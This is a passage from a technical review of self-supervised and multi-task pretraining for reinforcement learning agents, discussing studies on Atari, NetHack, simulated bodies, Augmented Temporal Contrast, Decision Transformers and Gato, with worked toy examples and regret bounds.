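The reason researchers give most openly is a shortage of data. Xie and colleagues list it among the main obstacles, because reinforcement learning usually needs a reward designed for each task, while images and text are plentiful. This argument is weaker for self-supervised pretraining, which needs no rewards. Recordings are harder to find, because people post text and photographs online for their own reasons but rarely upload logs of joint torques. Schwarzer and colleagues, for example, might have preferred recordings from newer exploration agents, but the groups that built those agents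 had released neither code nor data.

Atari data, however, was plentiful. The public collection from which Schwarzer and colleagues took their weak and mixed recordings covers 57 games, each with five DQN training runs of 50 million steps, using different random seeds. Anyone with enough computing power could have pretrained one encoder on all 57 games. Scarce data therefore explains single-task pretraining better in robotics than in Atari.

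Benchmarks probably mattered more there, although no one in this literature says so directly. Atari 100k trains a new agent for each game, so the published median summarises 26 separate agents. D4RL scores each body on its own scale. Xie and colleagues knew of only one benchmark for pretraining in deep reinforcement learning, URLB, and it covers agents that explore online. They write that the field still lacked a principled way to evaluate offline and generalist pretraining.

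Mismatched formats are an obvious barrier between simulated bodies, because their lists of joint readings differ in length. But mismatched formats can't explain the Atari results, because the network receives every game as a picture of the same size, and every game uses the same joystick with one button.

Working on one task also makes it easier to tell what an objective does. If an encoder trained on two bodies performs badly, the cause may be the objective, the mixture of data or the size of the network. Yang and Nachum argue similarly for fixed recordings, which remove the confounding effects of exploration and of data that change during training. They don't extend the argument to working on one body at a time, so this reason is also an inference.

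Finally, early encoders were small. Schwarzer and colleagues note that earlier pretraining studies used DQN's three-layer network, which they call "a fixture of deep reinforcement learning." With that network, even pretraining on recordings of the same game helped very little, so researchers had little reason to add other games. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that networks should grow with the amount of pretraining data. If that is right, some early experiments may have missed a benefit that a larger encoder would have shown.

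### One game, seven rewards

Researchers kept pretraining on one task even after larger encoders and data sets became available. In *Accelerating exploration and representation learning with offline pre-training*, Mazoure, Bruce and colleagues (2023) pretrained a deep residual network on 184 million steps of human play, all from the game NetHack. NetHack is a dungeon adventure drawn in text characters. It offers 121 actions and can last close to a million steps, and only about 1% of human players ever finish it.

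The recordings cover about 16,000 games by ten top players on a public server, and contain no actions or rewards, only screens. Without actions, Mazoure and colleagues could not use inverse dynamics prediction, next-action prediction or any forward model that takes the action as input, so they used a contrastive loss on screens alone. The true match for a screen is a later screen from the same game, chosen at random, with shorter gaps more likely. The wrong candidates come from any point in any game.

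The encoder then stayed frozen while an agent learned seven tasks with Muesli, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The tasks differ only in their reward. Two give frequent rewards, one for increasing the game score and the other for uncovering new parts of the map. The other five give a single reward at the end. Two of these require reaching a certain depth in the dungeon, two require reaching a certain experience level, and one requires finding a character called the Oracle. The agent could take 500 million steps on the Oracle task and 200 million on each of the others.

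On the two tasks with frequent rewards, pretraining improved both the speed of learning and the final result. On the others it largely failed by itself, since an agent that never meets a reward can't learn from it, however good its encoder. To help it find the reward, the researchers added a bonus from an earlier method, Explore Like Experts. That method trains a second network $g$ on the same recordings to estimate how much time separates two screens (on a logarithmic scale), and pays the agent for apparent progress:

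$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda\, g(s_{t-\Delta}, s_t)$$

Here $\Delta$ is a fixed number of steps and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus made the five sparse tasks solvable, and adding the pretrained encoder sped up learning on all five. Reusing the progress network as the encoder worked much worse than training a separate encoder with the contrastive loss. Mazoure and colleagues published learning curves from five seeds per task rather than a table of scores, so the gains are hard to quantify.

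One encoder thus worked for seven different rewards. The test was fairly easy, though, because a good NetHack player goes deeper, gains levels and raises the score on the way to winning, so the recordings already show behaviour that all these tasks reward. The tasks also shared the same observations, actions and dynamics, and the study includes no encoder pretrained on another game.

### Early exceptions

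Other researchers had trained agents on several games years before, and *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari* (2018) describes two such attempts. Actor-Mimic trained one network to match the actions of expert agents in several games, then used its weights as the starting point for a new game. Progressive networks add a new network for each game and feed it the features of the earlier ones. This preserves what the earlier networks have learned, but the system grows with every game.

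*Visual Analogies between Atari Games for Studying Transfer Learning in RL* (2018) reports a small success. The researchers converted frames from Tennis and Breakout to resemble Pong, trained one agent on both, and then trained it on the real Pong. The agent reached its final level sooner than agents that started from Tennis or Breakout alone.

All these systems learned from expert actions or from rewards. Around 2020, the untested combination was pretraining on many tasks with neither.

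### What can differ between two tasks

A second task can differ from the first in its observations, actions, dynamics, reward or horizon, and its recordings can come from a different behaviour policy. Each difference affects some self-supervised objectives but not others. The table is derived from the definitions of the objectives.

| What differs | Example | Disturbed | Largely undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
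| Observations | two games with different graphics | every objective, through the shared encoder | none |
| Actions | the same button fires in one game and jumps in another | next-action, inverse and forward prediction | contrastive prediction from observations alone |
| Dynamics | a dry floor and an icy one | forward and inverse prediction, contrastive prediction over time | next-action prediction, if the recorded agents act alike |
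| Reward | cleaning a flat and mapping it | objectives that receive or predict rewards | all reward-free objectives, on the same recordings |
| Horizon | episodes of 1,000 and 100,000 steps | objectives that look far ahead | one-step prediction |
| Behaviour policy | expert play and random play | next-action prediction, contrastive prediction over time | forward prediction from state and action |

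Tasks that differ only in appearance may cause little trouble. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Transfer and Architectural Priors* (2018), a program generated games with identical rules and different graphics. An agent that had learned one game kept most of its layers frozen and relearned only those that read the screen. It reached a given reward about 50 times faster than an agent that started from scratch. But it trained with rewards, and its network was designed to keep the layers to be relearned separate from the rest.

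Contrastive losses have a less obvious problem with mixed observations. Suppose that an encoder trains on 26 games in equal shares, with the temporal contrastive loss that Yang and Nachum used, and that the wrong candidates come from all 26. An encoder that registers only which game a screen belongs to can reject 25 out of 26 wrong candidates. If it gives a high score $c$ to every screen from the same game and a very low one to the rest, the loss is about

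$$-c + \log\frac{e^{c}}{26} = -\log 26 \approx -3.3,$$

whereas an encoder that ignores its input gets 0. So the loss can fall a long way before the network has learned anything about how any game works. Drawing the wrong candidates from the same game avoids this.

The right horizon also varies by task. Mazoure and colleagues note that the parameter controlling how far ahead their loss looks depends on the environment. No single setting suits both a 1,000-step episode and an average game in their NetHack recordings, which runs to about 11,500 steps. An average look-ahead of 100 steps covers a tenth of the episode but less than 1% of the game.

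A different reward doesn't affect a reward-free loss, but it can change which information the agent will need later, so discarding information is risky when the target task is unknown. Xie and colleagues rate objectives on whether the representation keeps enough information about the state and whether it drops what is irrelevant. They rate reconstructing or predicting pixels as keeping the most and dropping the least, inverse dynamics prediction as the opposite, and forward prediction of representations as in between. An inverse model of *Ms. Pac-Man* can infer the direction of the joystick from the player's own movement, so its training does little to make it represent the ghosts, and an agent that has to avoid them needs that information.

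The influence of the behaviour policy is easiest to see in formulas. Mazoure and colleagues give the function that minimises their contrastive loss, up to a multiplicative term:

$$f^*(s_t, s_{t+\Delta}) \propto \log \frac{P(s_{t+\Delta} \mid s_t; \pi)}{P(s_{t+\Delta}; \pi)}$$

The policy $\pi$ of the recorded players appears in both probabilities. If a vacuum cleaner returns to its dock after every room in one set of recordings and wanders in another, the same two positions will be close in time in one set and far apart in the other. If the observation reveals the full state, one-step forward prediction estimates $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which doesn't contain $\pi$.

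Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *SMART*, a method that pretrains one model on several simulated bodies, describe both forward and inverse prediction as focused on policy-independent transition probabilities. For inverse prediction this is only partly right. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid s, s') = \frac{T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b T(s' \mid s, b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

If only one action leads from $s$ to $s'$, the policy cancels out. But if the vacuum cleaner is against a wall, driving forward and standing still both leave it in place, so the best guess of the action depends on what the recorded machine usually did there.

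### Two corridors

A toy example shows how a difference in dynamics can make prediction impossible. In corridor A, pressing a button moves the agent one cell to the right (+1). In corridor B, the same button moves it one cell to the left (−1). The corridors look identical, half the recordings come from each, and the network has to predict the movement $m$ from the position and the button. Its mean squared error is

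$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 - m)^2 = 1 + m^2.$$

The error is smallest at $m = 0$, where it is 1 in both corridors. The network then predicts that the agent will stay where it is, which never happens. It would have had no error if it had been trained on either corridor alone. A bigger network or more recordings wouldn't help, because the input doesn't show which corridor the agent is in.

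Unequal shares of data increase the error on the rarer task. With 90% of the data from corridor A, the best prediction is 0.8. The squared error falls to 0.04 in A and rises to 3.24 in B. The average over all the data falls to 0.36, even though the predictions for B are worse.

The error drops to 0 in both corridors if the input also includes one earlier transition in which the agent pressed the button and moved. The network can then infer which way the button works and predict the same movement again. A label naming the corridor would work as well during pretraining, but a new corridor would have no known label, whereas any agent can press the button once and observe the result. Models that take a stretch of the trajectory as input therefore have an advantage over models that take one observation at a time.

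Other objectives behave differently in the same corridors. Suppose each corridor also has a second button that always does the opposite of the first. Inverse prediction without history can then identify which button produced a step to the right only half the time at best. If the recorded agents pressed both buttons at random, a contrastive loss on positions alone has no conflict, because the next cell is equally likely to be on the left or the right in both corridors, but it also learns nothing about the buttons.

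Suppose instead that the buttons work the same way in both corridors and only the reward differs, with a coin at the left end of one and at the right end of the other. One function can then handle forward prediction in both corridors, but next-action prediction on expert recordings has a conflict, because the experts walk in opposite directions from the same cell.

This kind of ambiguity occurs between two robots of the same model carrying different loads, but it is probably rare between Atari games. A single screen is enough to tell Pong from Breakout, so a large enough network can learn separate rules for each. When adding data from other games lowers an agent's score, as it did in Schwarzer and colleagues' experiments, the more likely causes are limited network capacity, less training on the target game, or updates for different games that change the same weights in opposite directions.

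### Two lists of difficulties

Sun and colleagues list four ways in which pretraining for control is harder than pretraining for language or vision:

- The data shift. Trajectories come from particular behaviour policies, so the data in pretraining, fine-tuning and deployment can differ drastically.
- The tasks differ in their configurations, transition functions, rewards, states and actions.
- The aim is long-term reward, so the representation has to serve both the next action and distant consequences.
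- Good data and supervision are missing. For most real tasks, expert demonstrations and rewards don't exist or cost too much.

Xie and colleagues list the diversity of domains and tasks, the limited sources of data, and the difficulty of adapting quickly to a new task. Sun and colleagues also list the first two, along with distribution shift and long-term reward, but not adaptation. Xie and colleagues discuss distribution shift elsewhere as a basic problem of offline reinforcement learning. On adaptation, they point out that pretraining can produce quite different things, such as an encoder, a set of skills or an exploratory policy, and that each has to be used in its own way. Agents that build on pretrained skills often still need millions of steps in the new task.

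Most of these difficulties also arise with a single task. Yang and Nachum's encoders had to work across a shift from mediocre to expert data on a single body, and Schwarzer and colleagues had to tune the learning rates carefully before their agents adapted well to the same game they had trained on. Long-term reward is a problem in every game. Only the differences between tasks are specific to multi-task pretraining, but they make the other difficulties worse. For example, two tasks with different recorded agents bring more distribution shift.

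### Do language and images really share more?

Sun and colleagues support the second entry on their list by contrasting decision-making with language and vision. They write that in those fields "the underlying semantic information is often shared across tasks", whereas decision-making tasks differ in almost everything. They state this in their introduction and don't measure it.

The claim is plausible for actions and dynamics. Each game's programmer decides what a joystick button does, whereas the word "dog" means much the same in a novel and in a customer complaint. Liu, Jiao and Zhang also attribute the poor results of mixing Atari games to how few visual features the games share.

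Other results suggest that games share more than this. *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021) trained models on how the Atari console's memory changes from step to step, then used those models to help a network learn from the screen. The memory traces often helped even when they came from a different game. Some games, including Space Invaders, benefited from almost any other game's traces. Traces from Pong, Breakout, Battlezone and Skiing helped similar sets of games, and in all four the player moves along only one axis.

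*Pretrained Encoders are All You Need* (2021) found that encoders pretrained on ordinary images captured the state of Atari games about as well as self-supervised encoders trained on Atari. But an encoder that captures the state well does not necessarily make an agent play well, and results on control tasks are mixed. Xie and colleagues cite a study in which an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, worked very well for a simulated robot hand but poorly for the simulated bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite.

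The comparison also depends on what counts as a task. Translating a sentence and judging its tone are different tasks on the same kind of text, much as the seven NetHack tasks are different rewards in the same dungeon. Two Atari games are more like two languages with different scripts, or holiday photographs and X-rays. Some of the apparent advantage of language therefore comes from comparing language tasks within one domain with decision-making tasks across several. The remaining difference is mainly in actions and dynamics, which have no direct counterpart in text or photographs.

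### When pretraining can help, in theory

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves how much pretraining on some environments can help in another. The proofs assume that every task, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from one probability distribution $D$. The tasks share their states, actions and episode length, but differ in transitions and rewards. The total expected reward in an episode is at most 1.

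Some of their results concern an agent that isn't allowed to practise on the new task. For some sets of tasks, every fixed policy then falls short of the best policy for the task at hand, in some cases by an average of at least ½. The two-button corridors show why. Suppose an episode lasts one step and moving right gives a reward of 1. A policy that presses the first button with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$ in corridor A and $1 - p$ in corridor B. Its average across the two corridors is ½ for any $p$, while pressing the correct button in each would give 1.

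Ye and colleagues therefore advise that, when large losses are intolerable and the agent can't practise in the target environment, finding a training environment close to the target is more important than training on a diverse set. This advice favours something like single-task pretraining, although the early studies don't use any such theorem to justify their approach.

If the agent may practise for $K$ episodes, the measure of success is its regret, the total reward it misses along the way compared with the best policy for that task:

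$$\mathrm{Reg}_K = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim D}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V_M^{*} - V_M^{\pi_k}\right)\right]$$

Here $V_M^{*}$ is the expected reward per episode of the best policy in task $M$, and $V_M^{\pi_k}$ is that of the policy used in episode $k$. Ye and colleagues assume the learner knows $D$ exactly, which is the most that pretraining could provide. They prove that for some sets of tasks, as $K$ grows without limit, even this learner's regret can't fall below 1/16 of the regret of an algorithm that knows nothing about $D$. Prior knowledge is a fixed amount of information, and with enough practice the agent learns far more from the task itself.

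Ye and colleagues describe this as a limit of "at most a constant factor", but the theorem still allows regret to be up to 16 times smaller, which would be useful in practice. They conjecture that the true constant could be arbitrarily close to 1, in which case there would be no gain in the long run.

With a fixed number of episodes the outlook is better. Their algorithm, Policy Collection-Elimination, samples many tasks during pretraining, finds a good policy for each, and keeps a small collection such that nearly every task has a near-optimal policy in it. It also stores the reward that each policy should earn. On a new task, the agent tries the policy with the highest stored reward. If the actual rewards don't match the stored figure, it drops that policy and tries the next. Up to logarithmic factors, and apart from a smaller term, the regret is at most of the order of

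$$\sqrt{C(D)\,K} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sqrt{SAHK},$$

where $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. $C(D)$ is the smallest number of tasks that together have a probability of at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$.

For a task with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, the bound without pretraining is $1{,}000\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. Regret cannot exceed $K$, so this bound is uninformative for the first million episodes. If 25 tasks make up nearly all of the probability, the bound with pretraining is $5\sqrt{K}$, which becomes informative after a few dozen episodes. Ye and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. For example, if each of 25 slot machines is equally likely to be the good one, the agent has to try them, however long it has pretrained.

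Pretraining takes a lot of computation. The number of tasks to sample grows roughly as $C(D) \times K$, where $C(D)$ is the number of likely tasks and $K$ is the number of practice episodes. With 25 likely tasks and 10,000 episodes, that is about 250,000 draws. Most would repeat the same few tasks, but the algorithm still has to find a good policy for each draw because the draws aren't labeled by task.

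The positive result doesn't cover offline, reward-free data, because Policy Collection-Elimination acts in the sampled tasks and uses their rewards both to find policies and to estimate each policy's return. It also collects whole policies, whereas self-supervised pretraining usually produces an encoder. The negative results still apply where the other assumptions hold, because they cover even a learner that knows $D$ exactly, and reward-free recordings of other tasks can't provide more information than that learner already has.

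The assumption of shared states and actions rules out transfer from a walking body to a robot arm. Ye and colleagues also leave open what happens when the new task comes from a different distribution than the training tasks, which is usually the case when someone pretrains on whatever recordings exist.

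## An early test of shared visual encoders: Augmented Temporal Contrast

Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early test of pretraining on several environments without rewards or expert actions. They mainly studied whether a visual encoder can be trained without rewards. Deep reinforcement learning usually trains the encoder and the policy together from the reward ("end-to-end"), so an agent that rarely receives a reward also learns very little about what it sees. Stooke and colleagues instead trained the encoder with a separate objective, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), and used the reward only to train the policy. Their tests with several environments, which they call initial explorations, are a small part of the paper.

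### How the method works

ATC trains the encoder to match an observation with one from slightly later in the same recording. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take an observation $o_t$ and a later one, $o_{t+k}$. The gap $k$ is one step for the simulated bodies and three steps for Atari, or about a fifth of a second of play. Each observation is a stack of three or four recent frames, so it also shows movement.
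2. Shift the images at random by up to four pixels. This hardly changes what they show, so the encoder learns to rely less on exact pixel positions.
3. Pass the first observation through the encoder, a small convolutional network. A linear layer compresses the result into a code $c_t$ of 128 or 256 numbers.
4. Move the code forward in time with a small predictor network $h$, which gives $p_t = h(c_t) + c_t$. Because $h$ adds its output to the existing code, it only has to learn what changes.
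5. Pass the later observation through a second copy of the encoder and the linear layer. This copy follows the trained weights slowly, by $\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.99\,\bar\theta + 0.01\,\theta$.
6. Compare $p_t$ with the codes of all the later observations in the batch, using a contrastive loss much like the one in Yang and Nachum's study. In a batch of 256, one candidate is right and 255 are wrong.

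After pretraining, the researchers keep only the encoder.

No reward or action enters any of these steps, which is convenient when tasks differ. A cart with a pole on it takes one number as its action and a two-legged walker takes six, but ATC needs no common format for them. Nor does anyone have to balance a game that pays thousands of points against one that pays a handful. The drawback, as in the example of the two corridors, is that the network learns nothing about what each action does. Stooke and colleagues tried adding actions, both as an input and as something to predict, and saw no immediate improvement. (They did use rewards in one maze experiment, to choose which scenes the encoder should train on more often.)

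ATC worked well on single environments. With an encoder pretrained on recordings of the target environment and then frozen, agents matched or beat end-to-end learning in all four simulated-body environments tested, and beat it in three of four Atari games. ATC had some trouble with Atari, even one game at a time, when the encoder learned during play from ATC alone. Agents then kept up with end-to-end learning in five of eight games, but did notably worse in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*.

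### Four bodies, then four more environments

For the first multi-task test, Stooke and colleagues used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with several tasks each. The recordings came from four domains: a cart that balances a pole, a cup that catches a ball on a string, the walker and the half-cheetah. They trained a single encoder on all four for 20,000 updates, compared with 50,000 for each single-environment encoder. They then froze its weights and used it in eight separate agents, one for each of the four training environments and four others.

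In the four held-out environments, agents with the shared encoder did as well as or better than end-to-end agents. Three of these environments have bodies the encoder had never seen: a hopper, a pendulum, and a finger that spins an object. The fourth is a version of the cart and pole that gives a reward only when the pole is upright. The pretraining data included the cart and pole domain, so this environment tests transfer to a new reward rather than a new body.

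The biggest gains came in the sparse cart-and-pole task and in swinging up the pendulum, where rewards are also rare at first. An end-to-end encoder has almost nothing to learn from until the agent finds a reward, whereas the pretrained encoder is useful from the start. But an encoder pretrained only on recordings of the pendulum would have had the same advantage. The claim of success is based on a comparison with end-to-end learning, not with single-task pretraining. That comparison shows that an encoder can transfer to a new body, but not whether pretraining on four other bodies works better than pretraining on the new body alone.

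Stooke and colleagues overstate the quality of the recordings by calling them expert demonstrations. Each set holds the first 50,000 steps of an agent that was still learning its task, including 5,000 random actions. By the end, the agents had mastered the cart and cup tasks, but their average returns were only 514 on the walker and 630 on the half-cheetah, out of a possible 1,000. In Liu, Jiao and Zhang's grading, these are mixed data. That makes the result more useful in practice, since such recordings are easier to get than expert ones. As in the two 2021 studies, though, the recorded agents had learned from rewards.

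The agents also share few weights. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the shared encoder has about 30,000 weights, while each agent's policy network has more than a million. Each agent trains its policy network from scratch, so nothing about how to move carries over from one body to another.

### Eight Atari games

The Atari recordings contained 125,000 steps from each of eight games: *Alien*, *Breakout*, *Frostbite*, *Gravitar*, *Pong*, *Q\*bert*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. They came from DQN agents that had trained for 15 million steps. These agents, too, ranged in skill, and one in ten of their actions was random. As before, the encoder stayed frozen while a separate agent learned each game.

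An encoder trained on all eight games gave lower scores than single-game pretraining in three of them. Doubling the number of filters in each layer recovered part of the loss. Stooke and colleagues then trained encoders on seven games and tested each on the eighth. Scores fell in most of the held-out games but stayed well above those of agents with a frozen encoder of random weights. Because even random filters pass on some information about the screen, this gap means that some of what the encoder learned from seven games was useful in an eighth.

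A drop in score with the eight-game encoder is negative transfer, because its pretraining data included the target game. The seven-game encoder was pretrained without the target game, so its lower scores may only mean that it lacks features needed for that game.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Stooke and colleagues published the multi-task results as learning curves rather than a table of scores. They used at least four random seeds in the DeepMind Control test and did not report how many they used in the Atari test. With so few runs, the drop in three of the eight games could partly be noise.

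### Why the results differ

Sharing an encoder appears to work for simulated bodies and fail for Atari games partly because Stooke and colleagues used different baselines. They compared the shared encoder with end-to-end learning for simulated bodies, but mainly with single-game pretraining for Atari, which is a harder test. The two benchmarks also differ in the number of environments, the learning algorithm and how often the images are shifted.

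Of the possible explanations, encoder capacity has the most direct support. The Atari encoder was the three-layer network from DQN, with about 78,000 weights. Doubling its filters raised this to about 295,000 and improved scores. Stooke and colleagues conclude that capacity is a limiting factor. But a wider encoder might also help on a single game, so the improvement doesn't prove that sharing the encoder among eight games left too few filters for each. Capacity also can't fully explain the held-out results, because even a network with spare capacity isn't trained to represent an object that never appears in its data.

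A second explanation is visual similarity. The environments in the DeepMind Control Suite have similar lighting, floors and plain coloured bodies. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), which introduced them, also describes a standardised structure and a single physics engine. An encoder that can locate the walker's limbs may well locate the hopper's too. Atari games have much less in common, and the object that matters may be a ball a few pixels wide. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments never varied similarity while holding other factors fixed. Schwarzer and colleagues' later test counts somewhat against it, because joint pretraining lowered most scores even among similar games.

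The third is that the weights were frozen, so the encoder could not later learn anything it had missed in pretraining. Freezing does prevent the damage that Schwarzer and colleagues suspected occurs early in fine-tuning. *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (2023) links this danger to large differences between the pretraining tasks and the target task. Using *RePreM*, a method that fills in masked states and actions, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that freezing raised the median Atari score to 72%, from 51% with fine-tuning. But their encoder had trained on the same game, so it was less likely to lack anything important. Stooke and colleagues did not report a fine-tuned version of the shared encoder, so we can't tell from their results how much freezing lowered performance.

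Other studies suggest that freezing the encoder is not the only problem. Schwarzer and colleagues fine-tuned their multi-game encoders, and most scores still fell. Cai and colleagues pretrained a larger residual network on 24 Atari games, froze it, and report that it transferred to two unseen games, *Alien* and *Freeway*. They also used a different objective and half a million steps per game, four times as many as Stooke and colleagues, so their success can't be attributed to the larger network alone. Two games are also a small sample. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested ATC again in a larger Atari comparison.

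Two more causes are possible. The shared encoder may have trained less on each game, as in Schwarzer and colleagues' test. If it had the same 50,000 updates as the single-game encoders, it trained about an eighth as much on each game. The games may also need different settings. Randomly shifting every image hurt *Gravitar* and helped other games, so Stooke and colleagues shifted only one image in ten. A shared encoder has to use one setting for all the games, even if it isn't the best setting for each.

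### High accuracy, low reward

ATC's built-in measure of success is how often the network picks the right match. Stooke and colleagues remark that this accuracy did not predict how much reward an agent would later earn with the encoder. The observation is anecdotal, but their analysis of *Breakout* shows how accuracy can fail to predict reward.

In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Stooke and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen each encoder responded to most. An encoder trained without random shifts relied heavily on the paddle. The paddle's position is a good clue for matching two screens a moment apart, but an agent also needs the ball's position. Adding random shifts and building the batches from stretches of consecutive play raised the agent's scores and moved the encoder's focus to the area near the ball, where the encoder of a fully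 trained end-to-end agent also focuses.

Wrong candidates are harder to reject when they come from consecutive play. Screens from random moments differ in many ways, including the number of bricks left, whereas neighbouring screens differ mainly in the positions of the ball and the paddle. The change probably lowers accuracy while improving the encoder, but it made no difference in the other Atari games tested.

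Mixing environments can also inflate accuracy, because the encoder can succeed by recognising only which game a screen comes from. Mixed batches from the four simulated bodies allow the same shortcut, so it doesn't explain why the results were worse on Atari.

Tuning pretraining takes a lot of compute because accuracy on the pretraining task doesn't reliably predict reward. Researchers can't use that accuracy to choose between two encoders or decide when to stop training one. They have to train an agent on top of each encoder and measure its reward, and for a shared encoder they have to do this in every environment that matters.

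## Multi-task pretraining with rewards or expert actions: Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer

Stooke and colleagues' shared encoders can't choose actions by themselves, so each agent still has to learn from rewards what to do. Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, both from 2022, are instead whole policies pretrained on many tasks, so that one network can act in all of them without further training. Their pretraining relied on labels, which were recorded rewards for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer and expert actions for Gato. They are the main alternative to self-supervised pretraining across tasks.

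### Asking for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned offline reinforcement learning into a matter of predicting the next item in a sequence. They describe each time step of a trajectory by three items,

$$(\hat{R}_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T,$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the return-to-go. A transformer receives the items for a stretch of consecutive steps, in this order, and learns to predict each action from everything before it. For discrete actions the loss is

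$$-\log P_\theta(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{\le t}, s_{\le t}, a_{<t}).$$

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner earns +1 for each patch it cleans, and it cleaned 30 patches in one recorded run and 50 in another. In the first run, the return-to-go is 30 at the start and 20 after ten patches. The network learns which actions led to a total reward of 30 and which led to 50. To use the network, someone sets the first return-to-go to 50, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives.

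In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the network only on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. When they asked for the highest possible return at each node, it produced shortest paths. On nine D4RL data sets, the method's average score was 74.7, against 46.4 for behavioural cloning and 63.9 for CQL, a standard offline version of Q-learning.

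Much of the gain over cloning seems to come from ignoring bad runs. Chen and colleagues found that cloning only the best-scoring part of the D4RL data often worked about as well as the Decision Transformer. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the comparison on D4RL data in which all reward comes at the end of the episode. They trained a small network to clone the top 10% of trajectories, and it averaged 78 against 75 for the Decision Transformer. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but the small network had half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

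The Decision Transformer also has trouble with stitching, which means combining the good parts of different trajectories. Suppose one recorded run goes from the bedroom to the hall and gets stuck there, while another goes from the kitchen through the hall to the dock. Q-learning can assign the hall a high value based on the second run and pass that value back to the bedroom. In the Decision Transformer's training data, every run that starts in the bedroom has a low return, so nothing marks the hall as the better choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the method's "central limitation".

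### One model for 41 games

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single model on 41 Atari games. They drew on the same public collection of DQN training runs that Schwarzer and colleagues used for the weak and mixed data. They used two runs per game, each with 50 million steps, for a total of 4.1 billion steps ranging from beginner to expert play.

At each step, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer receives the screen as 36 square patches, followed by a return, an action and a reward. Its input covers four steps at a time, or 156 tokens. It predicts the return, the action and the reward, but not the next screen. All the games use the same 18 joystick actions, so actions don't need to be converted between games.

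With 41 games, choosing a target return by hand for each is impractical. Lee and colleagues therefore put the return after the screen in the sequence, so that the model predicts which returns are likely, and then shifted this prediction upwards. The model samples a return $R$ with log-probability

$$\log P_\theta(R \mid \dots) + \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}},$$

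up to a constant, with $\kappa = 10$, $R_{\text{low}} = -20$ and $R_{\text{high}} = 100$. A return of 80 gets a bonus 5 higher than a return of 20, which multiplies its relative probability by $e^5$, or about 148. The model will therefore usually aim for 80 unless it considers 80 at least 148 times less likely than 20.

The largest of the three models, with 200 million parameters, took eight days to train on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Its interquartile mean score was 126% of the human score, compared with 101% for the recordings. Larger models consistently did better. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model only once, but five runs of the 40-million-parameter model varied little, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 5 points.

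Agents trained on one game each still did best. Those that Lee and colleagues describe used conventional reinforcement learning, so the gap doesn't show how much a Decision Transformer loses by sharing its weights among 41 games. The model also did very poorly in some games, which its average score doesn't show. In *Video Pinball* it scored about 1,000 points, against 85,000 for an agent that had learned all the games by playing them, although it beat the same agent in *Breakout* by 291 points to 33.

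### New games from little data

Lee and colleagues held five games out of pretraining: *Alien*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Star Gunner*. For each game, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 1% of the recordings, without selecting for quality. In all five, the model beat every other pretraining method, including the simple contrastive loss (here called CPC) and ACL, both of which Yang and Nachum had studied. All the pretrained agents beat a CQL agent trained only on that 1% of the recordings.

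From this, Lee and colleagues conclude that learning to represent states isn't enough for good transfer. The evidence for that is weak, because the self-supervised methods had several disadvantages:

- Their encoder was a small convolutional network, while the Decision Transformer had 200 million parameters.
- The wrong candidates in the CPC loss came partly from other games, which allows the shortcut of recognising only the game.
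- During fine-tuning, agents with self-supervised encoders copied good and bad play alike, while the Decision Transformer could still ask for high returns.

The last of these concerns the use of rewards in fine-tuning and has nothing to do with pretraining.

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) comes closer to a fair test. Its method, Scaled Q-learning, adapts CQL to large residual networks. After pretraining on 40 games and fine-tuning on 1% of a new game's recordings, the network scored 45% higher on average than the same network trained on the 1% alone. Recordings from other games therefore help when recordings of the target game are this scarce, although they often hurt performance when Schwarzer and colleagues had plenty of data on the target game.

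The same paper tested a self-supervised encoder with 80 million parameters, which had learned to fill in hidden patches of Atari screens. It performed poorly even though fine-tuning used the same Q-learning objective. This result is harder to explain away than those of Lee and colleagues, but the encoder stayed frozen, which may have hurt its performance.

Pretraining with rewards also helped when the network practiced changed versions of familiar games. After 3 million frames of practice on harder versions of *Breakout*, *Freeway* and *Hero*, the pretrained network did better than a DQN agent did after 50 million. In a preliminary test of online practice on *Space Invaders*, which was new to the networks, none of the pretrained encoders did well. The researchers suspect that agents don't learn how to explore from recordings.

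### Gato

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Gato on a wider variety of tasks. Of its 604 tasks, 596 were control tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated bodies, navigating 3D mazes, solving puzzles and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Text and captioned images made up just under 15% of the training samples.

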